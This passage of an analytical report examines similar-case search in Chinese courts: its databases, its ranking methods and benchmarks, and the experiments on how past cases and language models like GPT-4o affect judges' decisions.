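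A missing acquittal matters more when the judge doubts whether to convict, because it may be the only sign that another court found similar evidence too weak. Missing light or suspended sentences matter more when the judge is deciding how long a sentence should be. It is unclear whether the real gaps raise or lower the average sentence, because Wu and Yang estimate how many cases are missing but not how those cases ended.

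### A small pool of selected cases

By contrast, the People's Courts Case Database has few cases to search. It held just over 5,300 in March 2026, or about one for every 31,000 documents on China Judgments Online. People chose each case through a process that Finder (2024) describes in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*. Lower courts, universities or members of the public recommend a case, and judges of the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court discuss whether it applies the law properly, is well reasoned and has the right "value orientation". One of the court's leaders then approves it, and the court's Research Office reviews its substance and format.

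Someone therefore checks whether a decision was right before it enters the database, although the test is partly political. China Judgments Online has no such check, and it includes careless judgments alongside careful ones.

The drawback is that the curated database shows very little variation. Its working rules, partly reproduced in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, generally allow no more than two reference cases on the same specific legal issue. When Finder searched for "sexual harassment" in 2024, she found three cases, one of them a Guiding Case, which is too few to work out a usual range of damages. The database also could not have included all ten robberies described above, and whoever chose two of them would have determined which ones the judge saw.

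Finder asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges in major cities about the database. All said they would consult it, partly because they have to. Several found too few cases in any one area of law to make a proper comparison. One complained that the editors had cut too many facts and left out party names and case numbers, which makes the original judgment hard to trace.

The court has since tried to widen the database's coverage. *Top court adds over 5,000 cases in online archive* (Cao, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the database covered all common criminal charges and frequent causes of dispute, and that about 43% of its cases were civil and nearly 38% criminal. But in March 2026 China Daily quoted a complaint that the database was slow to add new types of case, especially in fields such as technological innovation. In those fields, a judge is least likely to find an answer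 elsewhere.

### Preparing the text

Before search software can compare two judgments, it has to identify which parts matter. A Chinese criminal judgment usually begins with the parties and the history of the proceedings, then sets out the facts, the court's reasoning and the decision. The software may also have to split the text into words, because written Chinese has no spaces between them.

The next step is to pull out the facts and legal elements. Shu, Demeter and colleagues (2024), in *LawLLM*, built a system for American cases that uses GPT-4, a large language model, for this. They instruct it to summarise the facts and events of each case and leave out the verdict, which it records separately as a win for one side, a settlement or a dismissal. Zhang and Dou, in *Case Retrieval for Legal Judgment Prediction in Legal Artificial Intelligence*, reduce each Chinese criminal case to the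 facts, the article of the law, the charge and the prison term.

Everyday resemblance between cases can be misleading. If a defendant stole a credit card and then used it, theft cases are a closer match under Chinese law than credit card fraud cases. A layperson might look for fraud cases, and software that has extracted only the story, without its legal classification, may well make the same mistake.

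### Matching words

An old and still common way to find candidates is to count shared words. The standard formula, BM25, gives a past judgment a score for each word in the query and adds the scores up:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the judgment, *L* is the judgment's length and *A* is the average length in the database. The settings *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the "inverse document frequency", measures how rare the word is:

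IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of judgments in the database and *n* is the number that contain the word. A rare word therefore counts for more than a common one. Repeating a word raises the score by less and less each time, and a long judgment scores lower than a short one with the same number of matches.

Suppose the judge types "robbery, knife, taxi" into a database of 1,000 judgments that average 1,000 words each. Judgments A and C are 1,000 words long, and B is 2,000. The numbers in brackets show how often each word appears.

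| Query word | Judgments containing it | IDF | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robbery | 500 | 0.69 | 1.23 (5) | 0.74 (2) | 1.23 (5) |
| knife | 100 | 2.30 | 3.16 (2) | 1.63 (1) | 0 (0) |
| taxi | 20 | 3.89 | 0 (0) | 5.03 (3) | 0 (0) |
| Total | | | 4.4 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

B ranks first, almost entirely because "taxi" is a rare word. That helps a judge who is looking for robberies of taxi drivers, but not one who is deciding how much a confession should shorten the sentence. C ranks last. If C describes a man who held a "blade" to a "cab driver", it may be the closest case of the three, but BM25 misses the match because the clerk used different words.

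### Matching vectors

Learned vectors are meant to help the search find similar cases that use different words. A neural network trained on large amounts of text turns the facts of each case into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The software compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, with made-up vectors of only two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 with a past case at (0.8, 0.6), but only 0.6 with one at (1, 0).

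Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and no lawyer could tell what any of them means. With BM25, a judge can at least see that the word "taxi" put a case at the top.

Zhang and Dou built a program that imitates a judge looking up old cases. It represents cases as vectors, finds the past cases nearest to the new one, attaches the average of their vectors to the new case's vector, and predicts the article, the charge and the prison term. They chose an equal number of past cases for each charge under each article so that common offences would not crowd out the others. On the smaller of their two collections of Chinese cases, the program predicted the right charge 89.3% of the time. It predicted the right prison term, out of 11 brackets, 38.0% of the time, compared with 40.6% for a program that did not look up past cases. In this test, finding cases with similar facts helped a little with the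 charge but not with the length of the sentence, which is what sentencing judges most often want from a search.

### Re-ranking by a language model

Closely comparing a new case with every judgment in a large database would take too long, so many systems first fetch a short list by matching words or vectors, then rank it with a slower model. In *LawLLM*, the system fetches the ten nearest cases by vector search and shuffles them. A language model with about seven billion parameters, which Shu and colleagues trained further on American cases, then reads all ten and picks the one most like the new case.

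A re-ranker can only choose among the cases it receives. If the word search missed judgment C, no language model will bring it back.

Training can add a less obvious error. Shu and colleagues needed a correct answer for each example, and they used the case that the vector search had ranked highest. The model therefore learned to agree with the vector search, and a high score in their test shows only that agreement, because no lawyer judged which case was most similar. Their separate test on precedents is more informative because they used cases that judges had actually considered and hid each one among nine others that looked similar but were not precedents. They stress that a real precedent may look unrelated on its face. A search by resemblance can miss such a case even when it works as intended.

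*Structure-aware legal case retrieval via graph-based structural modeling and dense semantic retrieval* (Li, 2026) combines several of these methods. Its system uses a legal language model to build a network of the legal relations in each case, such as how the elements of the case connect. The system compares these networks, compares learned vectors of the same texts, and merges the two scores to re-rank the list. Li reports that it beat representative earlier methods on several measures on LeCaRD, a standard Chinese test collection, and that the network makes it easier to see why two cases matched. Seeing why cases matched may help a judge more than a slightly better score, since the judge has to explain the search in a report.

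### How researchers score a ranking

Researchers need test cases with known answers to compare search methods. Ma and colleagues published one such set, LeCaRD, in 2021. Each query is a criminal case with 30 candidate cases, each labeled for relevance on a four-level scale. The larger LeCaRDv2 has 800 queries and more than 55,000 documents, according to Wang and colleagues, who took the robbery case for their experiment from it.

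A common measure of ranking quality is NDCG, "normalised discounted cumulative gain". It gives points for each relevant case on the list, with fewer points for cases further down. The case in position *i* gets its relevance grade divided by log₂(i + 1), so the divisor is 1 in first position, 1.58 in second and 2 in third.

Suppose three cases have relevance grades of 3, 2 and 0, and the software lists them in the order 3, 0, 2. The list scores 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4.0 points. The best possible order, 3, 2, 0, scores 3 + 2/1.58 = 4.26. NDCG is the first number divided by the second, or 0.94. The worst order, 0, 2, 3, would have an NDCG of 0.65.

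If the case with grade 3 rested on a misreading of the criminal code, the score would still be 0.94. A system that detected the mistake and moved the case to the bottom would score lower, because the grade measures only how much the case resembles the query. Researchers who tune a system to raise its NDCG therefore have no reason to make it rank wrongly decided cases lower.

Both test collections are also limited to criminal cases, but the 2020 rules require judges to search mainly when the law is unclear, which happens in many civil and commercial disputes. A good score on LeCaRD is therefore weak evidence of how well a system finds cases on a disputed loan clause.

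The candidates come from search engines. Wang and colleagues describe the 30 candidates for each LeCaRDv2 query as the top BM25 results in one place and as the output of several combined models in another. Either way, a relevant case that the search missed would not be among the 30, and a new system might get no credit for finding it.

### What lawyers and ranking models attend to

A laboratory study examined how people judge whether a past case is relevant. Its 72 participants had specialised in criminal law, had specialised in another branch of law or had not specialised in law. They read Chinese criminal cases, judged whether past cases were relevant to those cases and highlighted the passages they had paid attention to. The researchers told them to look first at the key elements of the offence and then at its key circumstances.

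Participants highlighted most in the first 30% of a judgment, where the story begins. Highlighting then fell, and rose again near the end, where the court gives its reasons. The court's reasoning had the highest share of highlighted text of any part, while the final decision had little. Specialists in criminal law focused more than the others on the middle of the judgment, which contains the detailed facts and evidence. Participants without legal training focused more on the parties and the earlier proceedings, which seldom help. They also made more mistakes, and often the same ones, so they sometimes agreed with each other more than trained lawyers did.

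The researchers then compared these highlights with what three ranking methods weighted most heavily. Two of the methods, including BM25, counted words. The third was BERT, a neural language model trained first on 6.63 million Chinese criminal documents and then on LeCaRD. BERT's weights matched people's highlights better than the word counts did, but all three methods were closer to the participants without legal training than to the lawyers. The researchers inferred that the models relied mostly on surface features of the text, such as shared keywords, and used little legal knowledge.

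The weights inside a neural network are only a rough guide to why it gives an answer, and BERT is far weaker than the models courts can use now, so the gap may have narrowed. The study also showed a way to narrow it with little data. The researchers first trained BERT to put its weight on the passages that law-trained participants had highlighted, using just 12 queries and 48 past cases, and then trained it to judge relevance. Its rankings improved when it was given the facts or the court's reasoning, including on cases nobody had highlighted. They did not improve reliably when it was given the final decision, which had very few highlights to learn from.

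BERT is also limited to 512 tokens, the short pieces into which it splits text. The facts of a case often run longer than that, so the researchers had to truncate long texts. If the fact that distinguishes two cases, such as the robber returning the money, comes late in a long account, it may be cut. Newer models can process much longer texts, but *LawLLM* still summarizes its cases first, so details left out of the summary aren't compared.

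### Why the ranking cannot see a mistake

None of these steps checks whether the court decided the past case correctly. Shu and colleagues remove the verdict before matching, which makes sense if the aim is to predict outcomes without revealing the answer. As a result, the search treats a sound judgment and an unsound one on the same facts alike.

Zhang and Dou keep the outcome and treat it as the correct answer. They cleaned their data by removing cases with no charge or article, cases whose charge did not fit the article, and offences with fewer than 100 cases. This catches clerical errors, but a judgment that applied the wrong article consistently would pass. As with deviation alerts, an error that most courts share becomes the standard. Dropping rare offences also means the program misses some unusual cases where a judge would most want help.

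For relevance labels to include correctness, someone would have to decide which past judgments were wrong, and lawyers disagree about that far more than about whether two robberies are alike. The Supreme People's Court makes this decision for the Case Database, but only for a few thousand cases, each of which goes through several rounds of review. An easier step would be to show judges the spread of outcomes among similar cases instead of only the top few cases, since a skewed list can shift the sentence a person proposes.

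### Reversed judgments and amended statutes

Some mistakes are already on record because a higher court has corrected them. According to the work report, Chinese courts decided 8,728 cases in 2025 in which prosecutors had protested against a judgment, and changed the outcome in 3,992. Retrials cleared 39 people of wrongful convictions that year, down from 116 in 2021. These numbers are small compared with the millions of cases that courts decide, but search systems should not offer the original judgments in these cases as models.

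The 2020 rules cover only judgments that are in force, so judges should not use a judgment that a higher court has replaced. The old judgment was written before the reversal, so the software needs another source to detect it. *LawLLM* stores the title, date, judge, parties, lawyers and summary of each case. Zhang and Dou's four items do not include a date. Neither format has a field for a later reversal or a change in the statute. These are research systems, and the products that courts buy may well store more, but courts publish little about them.

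Re-ranking the list with a language model does not by itself keep overturned judgments from the top. The model receives only the text of ten candidates and a question about similarity. Unless it learned in training that a higher court reversed one of them, or someone supplies that information, it will rank an overturned judgment with very similar facts as the best match.

Software could fairly easily identify many cases decided under statutes that have since been amended. A judgment gives its date and the articles the court applied, so a program could check these against a list of amendments and put a warning next to the case. The preference for judgments from the past three years is a crude way to avoid some outdated cases, though a law can change within three years.

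Reversals are harder for the program to handle because it must connect two documents, usually by their case numbers. Caixin found in January 2026 that courts in several regions routinely blacked out case numbers and judges' names before putting judgments online. Tang Ming, a lawyer and former judge of Beijing's high court, told Caixin that this made rulings hard to trace. An official of the Supreme People's Court called the practice improper the same day and ordered courts to correct it.

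Even with the numbers restored, the second document may not be online. When He Haibo checked cases that had drawn media attention, he found nothing online for 38% of them, and for some others he found only the first judgment or only the appeal. If the first judgment is online but the ruling that overturned it is not, even a judge who searches carefully will find the mistake without the correction.

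The Case Database handles outdated cases better because people maintain it. Its rules include a procedure for updating or deleting reference cases that are no longer appropriate, and Zhou and colleagues write that the Supreme People's Court will keep adding, revising and removing cases. But the database omits the original case numbers, so a judge who suspects that a reference case is outdated cannot easily look up what happened to it afterwards.

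## Experiments on how past cases change a decision

A search engine that lists mistaken judgments alongside sound ones does little harm if judges ignore the list, but it is hard to tell from court records whether they do. If a judge finds six harsh robbery judgments and imposes a harsh sentence, the list may have swayed the judge, or the robbery may have been a vicious one that resembled other vicious ones. Researchers avoid this problem by giving everyone the same case and randomly assigning them to groups that see different past cases. If the groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the past cases caused the difference.

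### Lists of lighter and harsher sentences

The robbery was one of four real cases in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, along with an intentional injury, a rape and a murder. Every participant sentenced all four defendants. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether to show a list of past cases with lighter, balanced or harsher sentences, so the same person might see a harsh list for the robbery and a lenient one for the murder. Participants were told the crime and given the relevant law, so they only had to decide the sentence. The researchers excluded five of the 94 participants for finishing in under half an hour, because a pilot had shown that nobody could do the work seriously in that time.

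The table gives the average sentences of the other 89, in months.

| Crime | Court's sentence | Lighter list | Balanced list | Harsher list | p, lighter v balanced | p, harsher v balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.065 | 0.129 |
| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 0.483 | 0.024 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 0.205 | 0.042 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 0.200 | 0.008 |

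The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large between two groups if the lists had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

Harsher lists raised the average sentence for three of the four crimes. For the robbery, the average was 12.5 months, or about a third, higher than with the balanced list, and the median doubled from 24 to 48 months. The average rose by about 14% for the rape and 20% for the murder. Lighter lists had no significant effect on the sentence for any crime. People who saw them gave the robber and the rapist sentences about four months shorter, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

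Wang and colleagues do not explain why only the harsher lists had a clear effect. One possible explanation is that prison terms bunch together at the low end and spread out at the top. The ten harshest sentences out of thirty robberies may then be much further from the middle ten than the ten lightest are, so a harsher list would have a larger effect. The paper's tables give the mix of cases on each list but not their average sentence, so readers can't use them to test this explanation.

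Participants who saw a balanced list were more lenient than the courts in all four cases. In the rape and murder cases, those who saw the harsher list came closest to the court's sentence. That sentence may have been wrong, but an upward shift in the table is not necessarily a move away from the right answer.

The researchers compared three groups on four crimes, which makes twelve tests, and a few of these can be significant by chance. A strict correction would require p below about 0.004, and only the difference between the lighter and harsher lists for the robbery meets that threshold. The murder figures also contain an error, since averages of 136.5 and 135.1 are too close to give a p-value of 0.20. A misprint in the balanced group's average would explain it, as that group's median was 126. Everyone saw six cases, so the experiment compares different lists but doesn't show how people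 would have sentenced without one.

### Why the injury case came out differently

In the injury case, participants who saw the balanced list gave the shortest sentences on average, and those who saw either skewed list gave longer ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they may be noise. The lightest punishments for the offence were supervision, which is served in the community, and detention, a short term in custody. Nobody who saw the lighter list chose either one, but 4 of the 30 people who saw the balanced list and 6 of the 32 who saw the harsher list did.

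People shown harsher lists chose the mildest punishments more often. The difference between none of 27 and 6 of 32 is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.03 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts), though the researchers noticed it only afterwards.

Wang and colleagues interviewed all ten people who had chosen these punishments, and all said the past cases had influenced them. Some saw similarities with the listed cases but thought the defendant's mitigating circumstances called for an even lighter punishment. Others thought the defendant's conduct was clearly less serious than that in the listed cases. Courts had punished the listed offenders with less than a year in prison, so they concluded that this defendant should not go to prison at all.

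Psychologists call the second pattern a contrast effect, in which a serious case makes the next one look mild. It is therefore hard to predict how a skewed search result will change a sentence. A list of serious cases with long sentences can raise it if the judge copies the numbers, or lower it if the judge compares the conduct. The upward effect was stronger for the robbery, the rape and the murder, but for a very minor offence the comparison seems to have mattered more for some people.

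### Anchors and reasons

The upward pull resembles anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand influences a later numerical judgment. *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018) collects examples from the law. The amount a plaintiff demands strongly affects the damages people award. In an experiment with US magistrate judges, those who knew that the defendant had filed a frivolous motion claiming the case was worth too little for the court to hear awarded less. In Germany, legal professionals sentenced an offender after a roll of dice had produced a random number, and that number affected their sentences as much as relevant numbers did.

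Anchoring seems to be common in legal decisions, though its effect may be weaker than published studies suggest. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a review that pooled earlier studies and estimated large effects. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that found nothing. They could not establish whether legal expertise or the relevance of the anchoring number makes a difference, though they saw hints that both might.

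Treating a past case as a reason differs from being anchored by it. Suppose the judge in the robbery case reads a past judgment that imposed 60 months. A judge who treats it as a reason will want to know why the court chose 60, and can distinguish the case if that robber carried a gun and this one did not. It also matters which court decided the case, and the judgment is no longer a reason if a higher court later reversed it. Anchoring doesn't depend on these facts, so the number 60 would have some influence even if it had come from a roll of dice.

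Chen and Li distinguish anchoring from respect for past cases by relevance, and add that the two can work together. A judge who respects the earlier court may be more influenced by the number it chose. Anchoring may also turn a vague respect for past cases into a specific number of months.

The robbery results fit both accounts. Six relevant judgments are evidence of how courts punish robbery, and a person with no sentencing experience would be unwise to ignore them. But the lists differed only because participants were randomly assigned different selections from the same thirty cases. Participants did not correct for this, presumably because they could not have known about it.

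This difference matters for correcting errors. If software marks one of the six judgments as overturned, a judge who uses past cases as reasons will set it aside, but a judge who has already seen its number may still be influenced by it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and Li tested this kind of warning, so it is unknown whether such warnings would undo the influence of bad judgments.

### One lenient ruling from Henan

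In July and August 2015, Chen and Li ran their own experiment with working judges on a question of law. They sent a short survey to 19 courts in ten Chinese regions, and judges returned 407 of the 488 forms. The form described a woman who had lived with her boyfriend for three months. He often beat her, and she stabbed him to death while he slept. Under a 2015 opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a victim of "long-term" domestic abuse who kills the abuser "may" receive a lighter sentence. The judges had to say whether the rule applied and how many years in prison they would impose.

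The rule does not define "long-term", and it leaves judges free not to use it. About half of the judges, picked at random, read one more sentence about a similar case that a court in Henan province had recently heard. The couple in that case had lived together for two months, and the court had given the woman a lenient sentence.

Among the judges who read that sentence and answered the question, 161 of 193 (83%) said the leniency rule applied, compared with 145 of 196 (74%) among the others (p = 0.026). The sentence raised the share by about nine percentage points, even though the form gave no reasons for the Henan court's ruling and that court has no authority over judges in, say, Shanghai or Guangdong.

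The sentences themselves did not change detectably. Chen and Li offer two explanations. The rule is permissive, so a judge might accept that leniency was lawful and still not feel enough sympathy to grant it. Alternatively, the judges may have been anchored only on the scale of months. Two months in Henan may have made three months seem long without affecting the sentences, which were in years. They cite an experiment in which estimating a blue whale's weight in pounds changed people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but estimating the whale's weight in tons did not.

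A third possibility is that the Henan ruling shortened sentences by too little for the survey to detect. Judges who thought the rule applied did give shorter sentences, whether or not they had read about the ruling. Suppose, for illustration, that they imposed five years and the others ten. If the ruling moved 9.4% of judges from ten years to five, the average would fall by 0.094 × 5 = 0.47 years, or less than six months. A survey of about 400 judges could easily miss a change that small when individual sentences differ by years. The finding that sentences did not change is therefore much weaker than the finding that interpretations did.

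Judges who had passed the national bar exam were more likely to follow the Henan court, while those who had not seemed to resist. A judge whom Chen and Li contacted afterwards said that colleagues without the qualification firmly believed that cases have no place in interpreting a statute. That is one person's impression, and the real cause may be a difference in age or training between the two groups.

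Chen and Li tested whether judges learn this respect for other courts on the job. In October 2015 they gave law students the same case online, and 385 completed the two versions that matched the judges' form. The Henan ruling's effects on students and judges were statistically indistinguishable. If judges had learned this respect on the job, the ruling should have affected them more than the students.

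Some of the judges may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and tried to provide it. Chen and Li think this is unlikely because the judges answered anonymously in their own offices and returned the forms in sealed envelopes. Judges who wanted to please the researchers would probably have shortened the sentences too. A more serious limit is that half of the respondents held master's degrees, compared with 30% of the judges in one large city in southern China. The survey was also brief, and a judge with the real file might have found better grounds for an answer than a one-line report.

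### A war-crimes appeal in Hangzhou

Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to be closer to a judge's normal work. In the spring of 2016 they recruited 48 judges who were attending academic writing courses at the judges' college in Hangzhou. Each judge received a full appeal on a laptop or tablet, consisting of an agreed statement of facts, a brief for each side, the trial judgment, the statute and one precedent. The judges had 50 minutes to uphold or reverse the conviction and write short reasons.

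The case came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations set up to try war crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. The researchers chose it because Chinese judges would not know the law. Only one of the 48 judges claimed any prior knowledge of it. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had been Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general. He had organised supplies of arms and personnel for the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. The trial court convicted him of aiding those crimes. The appeal court had to decide whether a person is guilty of aiding crimes only if the help was "specifically directed" at them, or whether any substantial help is enough. It required specific direction and reversed the conviction in 2013.

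Liu and colleagues invented a defendant with nearly the same story, and even the prosecution's brief agreed that he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. The outcome therefore depended on the legal rule. Each judge received one of three precedents at random:

- *Šainović*, a real case, held that specific direction is not required. It weakly supported conviction, because the officer in that case belonged to the same organisation as the killers, so a judge could distinguish it.
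- *Vasiljević*, also real, included specific direction in its definition of aiding. It weakly supported the defendant, because the court had not needed that part of the definition to decide the case.
- *Bešić* was the real appeal ruling on Perišić under another name. The facts were the same in every way that mattered, so a judge who followed it would have to reverse.

The judges upheld the conviction in 18 of 21 cases with *Šainović* (86%), 14 of 17 with *Vasiljević* (82%) and 4 of 10 with *Bešić* (40%). The rates were almost the same with the two weak precedents, *Šainović* and *Vasiljević*, although they pointed in opposite directions. With the strong precedent, *Bešić*, the rate was less than half as high. A gap as large as the one between *Bešić* and *Šainović* would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time, and one as large as that between *Bešić* and *Vasiljević* about 3.9%.

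The computer also recorded what the judges read. They spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first. The precedents were much longer than the statute, but no judge had time to read either in full, so these times reflect what the judges chose to read.

Only 14 of the 48 judges (29%) mentioned the precedent in their reasons; eight said they were following it and six said they were not. When Liu and colleagues excluded these 14, the strong precedent had almost the same effect, so the judges who never mentioned it were apparently following it too. A losing party cannot argue that the precedent was wrong or different from their case if the judgment does not show that it played a part. Measuring how often Chinese judges cite past cases in actual judgments would require court data.

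The experiment's weak point is that the strong group, which received *Bešić*, had only ten judges, about a fifth of the participants. Liu and colleagues had expected nearly every judge to follow *Bešić*, so they thought a smaller group would be enough to show its effect. They later called this a mistake. Four of the ten judges upheld, so the true rate among judges like these could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If one of the six who reversed had upheld instead, the p-value for the comparison with *Šainović* would have been about 0.07.

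The researchers also randomly made the defendant either an unsympathetic Serb or a sympathetic Croat, a difference that had nothing to do with the law. Of the ten judges given the strong precedent, three of the four who saw the Serbian defendant upheld the conviction, compared with one of the six who saw the Croatian defendant. The precedent may mainly have made judges feel free to acquit a man they already had some sympathy for, but the groups are too small to be sure.

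Liu and colleagues also checked the written reasons for signs of confusion and found that seven judges had ignored the law or contradicted the agreed facts. Without those seven, the rates were 89%, 80% and 50%, and the differences were weaker (p = 0.10 for all three groups together). The researchers still think a large effect is plausible, because *Bešić* was as close to a decisive precedent as one can get.

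### The same appeal in seven countries

The Hangzhou experiment was the Chinese part of the seven-country study by Spamann et al., which also covered Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany, India and the United States. The study used the same kinds of precedent and the same two defendants for all 299 judges. The researchers also asked the judges for a prison sentence and randomly showed them a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor.

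Across all seven countries the precedents made hardly any difference. The title of the published article includes the phrase "No Precedent Effects". *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, a 2020 working paper by the same team (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues), is a little more cautious and calls the effect "barely detectable". The team estimated a smaller effect for precedent than for the defendant's character or the sentence anchor, neither of which should matter legally, and could rule out a precedent effect much larger than those.

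The strong precedent cut convictions by half in Hangzhou but had almost no effect overall, and averaging explains part of the difference. If the 48 Hangzhou judges are the Chinese share of the 299, they make up about 16% of the sample. Even if the strong precedent lowered the conviction rate by 44 percentage points in China and had no effect elsewhere, the rate across the whole sample would fall by about 0.16 × 44 = 7 points, which a study of this size could easily fail to distinguish from chance.

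The estimate from Hangzhou is probably also too high. In a small sample, only a large gap can reach statistical significance, so the gaps that do reach it tend to exaggerate the real effect. Only ten judges saw *Bešić*, so a chance difference of two or three votes would account for much of the result. The larger study makes 44 points hard to believe as a general figure, though it doesn't show that the case had no effect on the Chinese judges. Chen and Li's estimate of nine points, from about 390 judges, is a safer guide to how much one case from another court influences a Chinese judge, although their question was different and their case was much less detailed.

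It is still possible that Chinese judges respond more to precedent than judges elsewhere, as the American results suggest. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), US federal judges decided the same appeal with one of the two weak precedents. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. The Hangzhou judges, by contrast, seem to have followed the strong precedent but mostly did not mention it. However, the American judges saw only weak precedents, which had no effect in Hangzhou either.

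In both countries, the judges' written reasons were a poor indication of what had affected their decisions, which makes it hard to measure the influence of similar-case search by counting citations.

The null result is weak evidence about how judges respond to higher-court precedents, Guiding Cases or the results of a similar-case search. The precedents came from the court on which the judges imagined themselves sitting, so participants could depart from them without risking reversal or breaking the rules on Guiding Cases. Participants also received a single precedent that both sides had argued about in their briefs, whereas a similar-case search returns several past judgments that the parties may not have argued about.

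Other experiments with real judges have found similarly faint effects of law. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case, varying the applicable law, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and which party deserved sympathy. It found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions, and none that sympathy did. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) reviewed the direct tests and called the effect of law "puzzlingly weak", but noted that there have been few of them.

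### Students as stand-ins for judges

Judges are hard to recruit, so researchers often use law students. How far the robbery results apply to judges depends on whether students decide cases in similar ways.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 US federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the war-crimes appeal. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy for the defendant and not on the precedent, while the opposite was true of the students. Holste and Spamann conclude that only the results of fairly realistic experiments, above all those with real judges, are likely to carry over to courts.

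The students in Chen and Li's study, by contrast, reacted to the Henan ruling much as judges did. The very different tasks may explain the disagreement. A one-page survey asks for a quick opinion on a vague word, and a student and a judge have about the same information for answering it. A full appeal file gives an experienced judge more ways to reach the result that seems just.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants had no practical experience or training in sentencing. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of robbers knows the usual range, so six cases on a screen should have less influence. But random numbers influenced German legal professionals, and the sentence anchors in the seven-country study had a larger estimated effect on real judges than the precedents did. A skewed list therefore probably shifts real sentences too. For a judge who knows the offence well,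 the shift is probably smaller than the 12.5 months in the robbery case, and for a new judge or a rare crime it is perhaps nearly that large. This is a guess, which could be checked by repeating the experiment with serving judges.

### Language models with the same file

Courts such as Shenzhen's now have software that drafts the reasoning of judgments, so how a language model responds to past cases matters in practice. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the American version of the war-crimes appeal experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, again varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

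GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students'. The precedent affected them strongly, but the defendant's character did not. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary, which the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, told it to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked, and GPT-4o's answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

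GPT-4o is now several generations old, but later tests gave similar results. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described further experiments. In one, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

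Posner doubts that following the rule strictly makes the models better judges. He pointed out that law students are rigid in the same way and that few people would want them on the bench. He and Saran argue that experienced judges who depart from the strict rule may be using judgment that the rule lacks. But the departures in the war-crimes case depended on the defendant's personality and nationality, which most people would call bias. A court that wants like cases decided alike might reasonably prefer the model here.

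The two precedents in the American experiment contradict each other on whether aiding requires specific direction, so at least one of them gets the law wrong. The federal judges gave neither much weight, while GPT-4o tended to follow whichever one was in the file. If drafting software handles search results in the same way, it could base a draft on a mistaken judgment that an experienced judge would have disregarded.

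A working court may be less exposed to this effect. Posner and Saran's models decided alone, whereas Shenzhen's judges reach a provisional decision before the model writes. The experiments also supplied the precedent as a document in the case file, so they provide little evidence of how strongly the thousands of judgments a model saw in training shape what it writes.

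## How judges use the results in practice

In the experiments, researchers chose the past cases and showed them to the judge. In a working court, someone has to find the cases first, and the judge may follow them, reject them or never read them. Published judgments record some of this, and the best evidence for the rest comes from people who have worked in the courts or visited them.

### Who does the searching

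The 2020 rules make the judge in charge of a case responsible for the search, but in practice the judge's assistant usually does it. Yuan Ye, the law student whose article on Supreme People's Court Monitor prompted Clarke's comments, interned at three courts between 2018 and 2022: a circuit court of the Supreme People's Court, a district court in Shenzhen and the Shanghai Financial Court. Yuan writes that an intern typically searches first, the assistant checks the results, and the judge receives what the assistant passes on. The judge sentencing the robber may therefore see six cases that an intern picked from a much longer list.

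Searching for similar cases is quick. The searcher filters the database by cause of action, the legal label for a type of dispute, and adds a keyword for the disputed point. Chinese judgments introduce the court's reasoning with the phrase "this court holds", so the searcher can jump there to see whether a case is useful. Someone who starts reading at that point may miss an earlier fact that distinguishes the case from the one being decided.

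Only 173 Guiding Cases existed at the end of 2021, so Yuan rarely found a similar one and turned to other judgments of the Supreme People's Court, then to those of the high courts. In the Shenzhen district court, Yuan also felt comfortable using judgments from a neighbouring district, although the official tiers leave these out. Judges there apparently want to know what their peers are doing as well as what higher courts have said.

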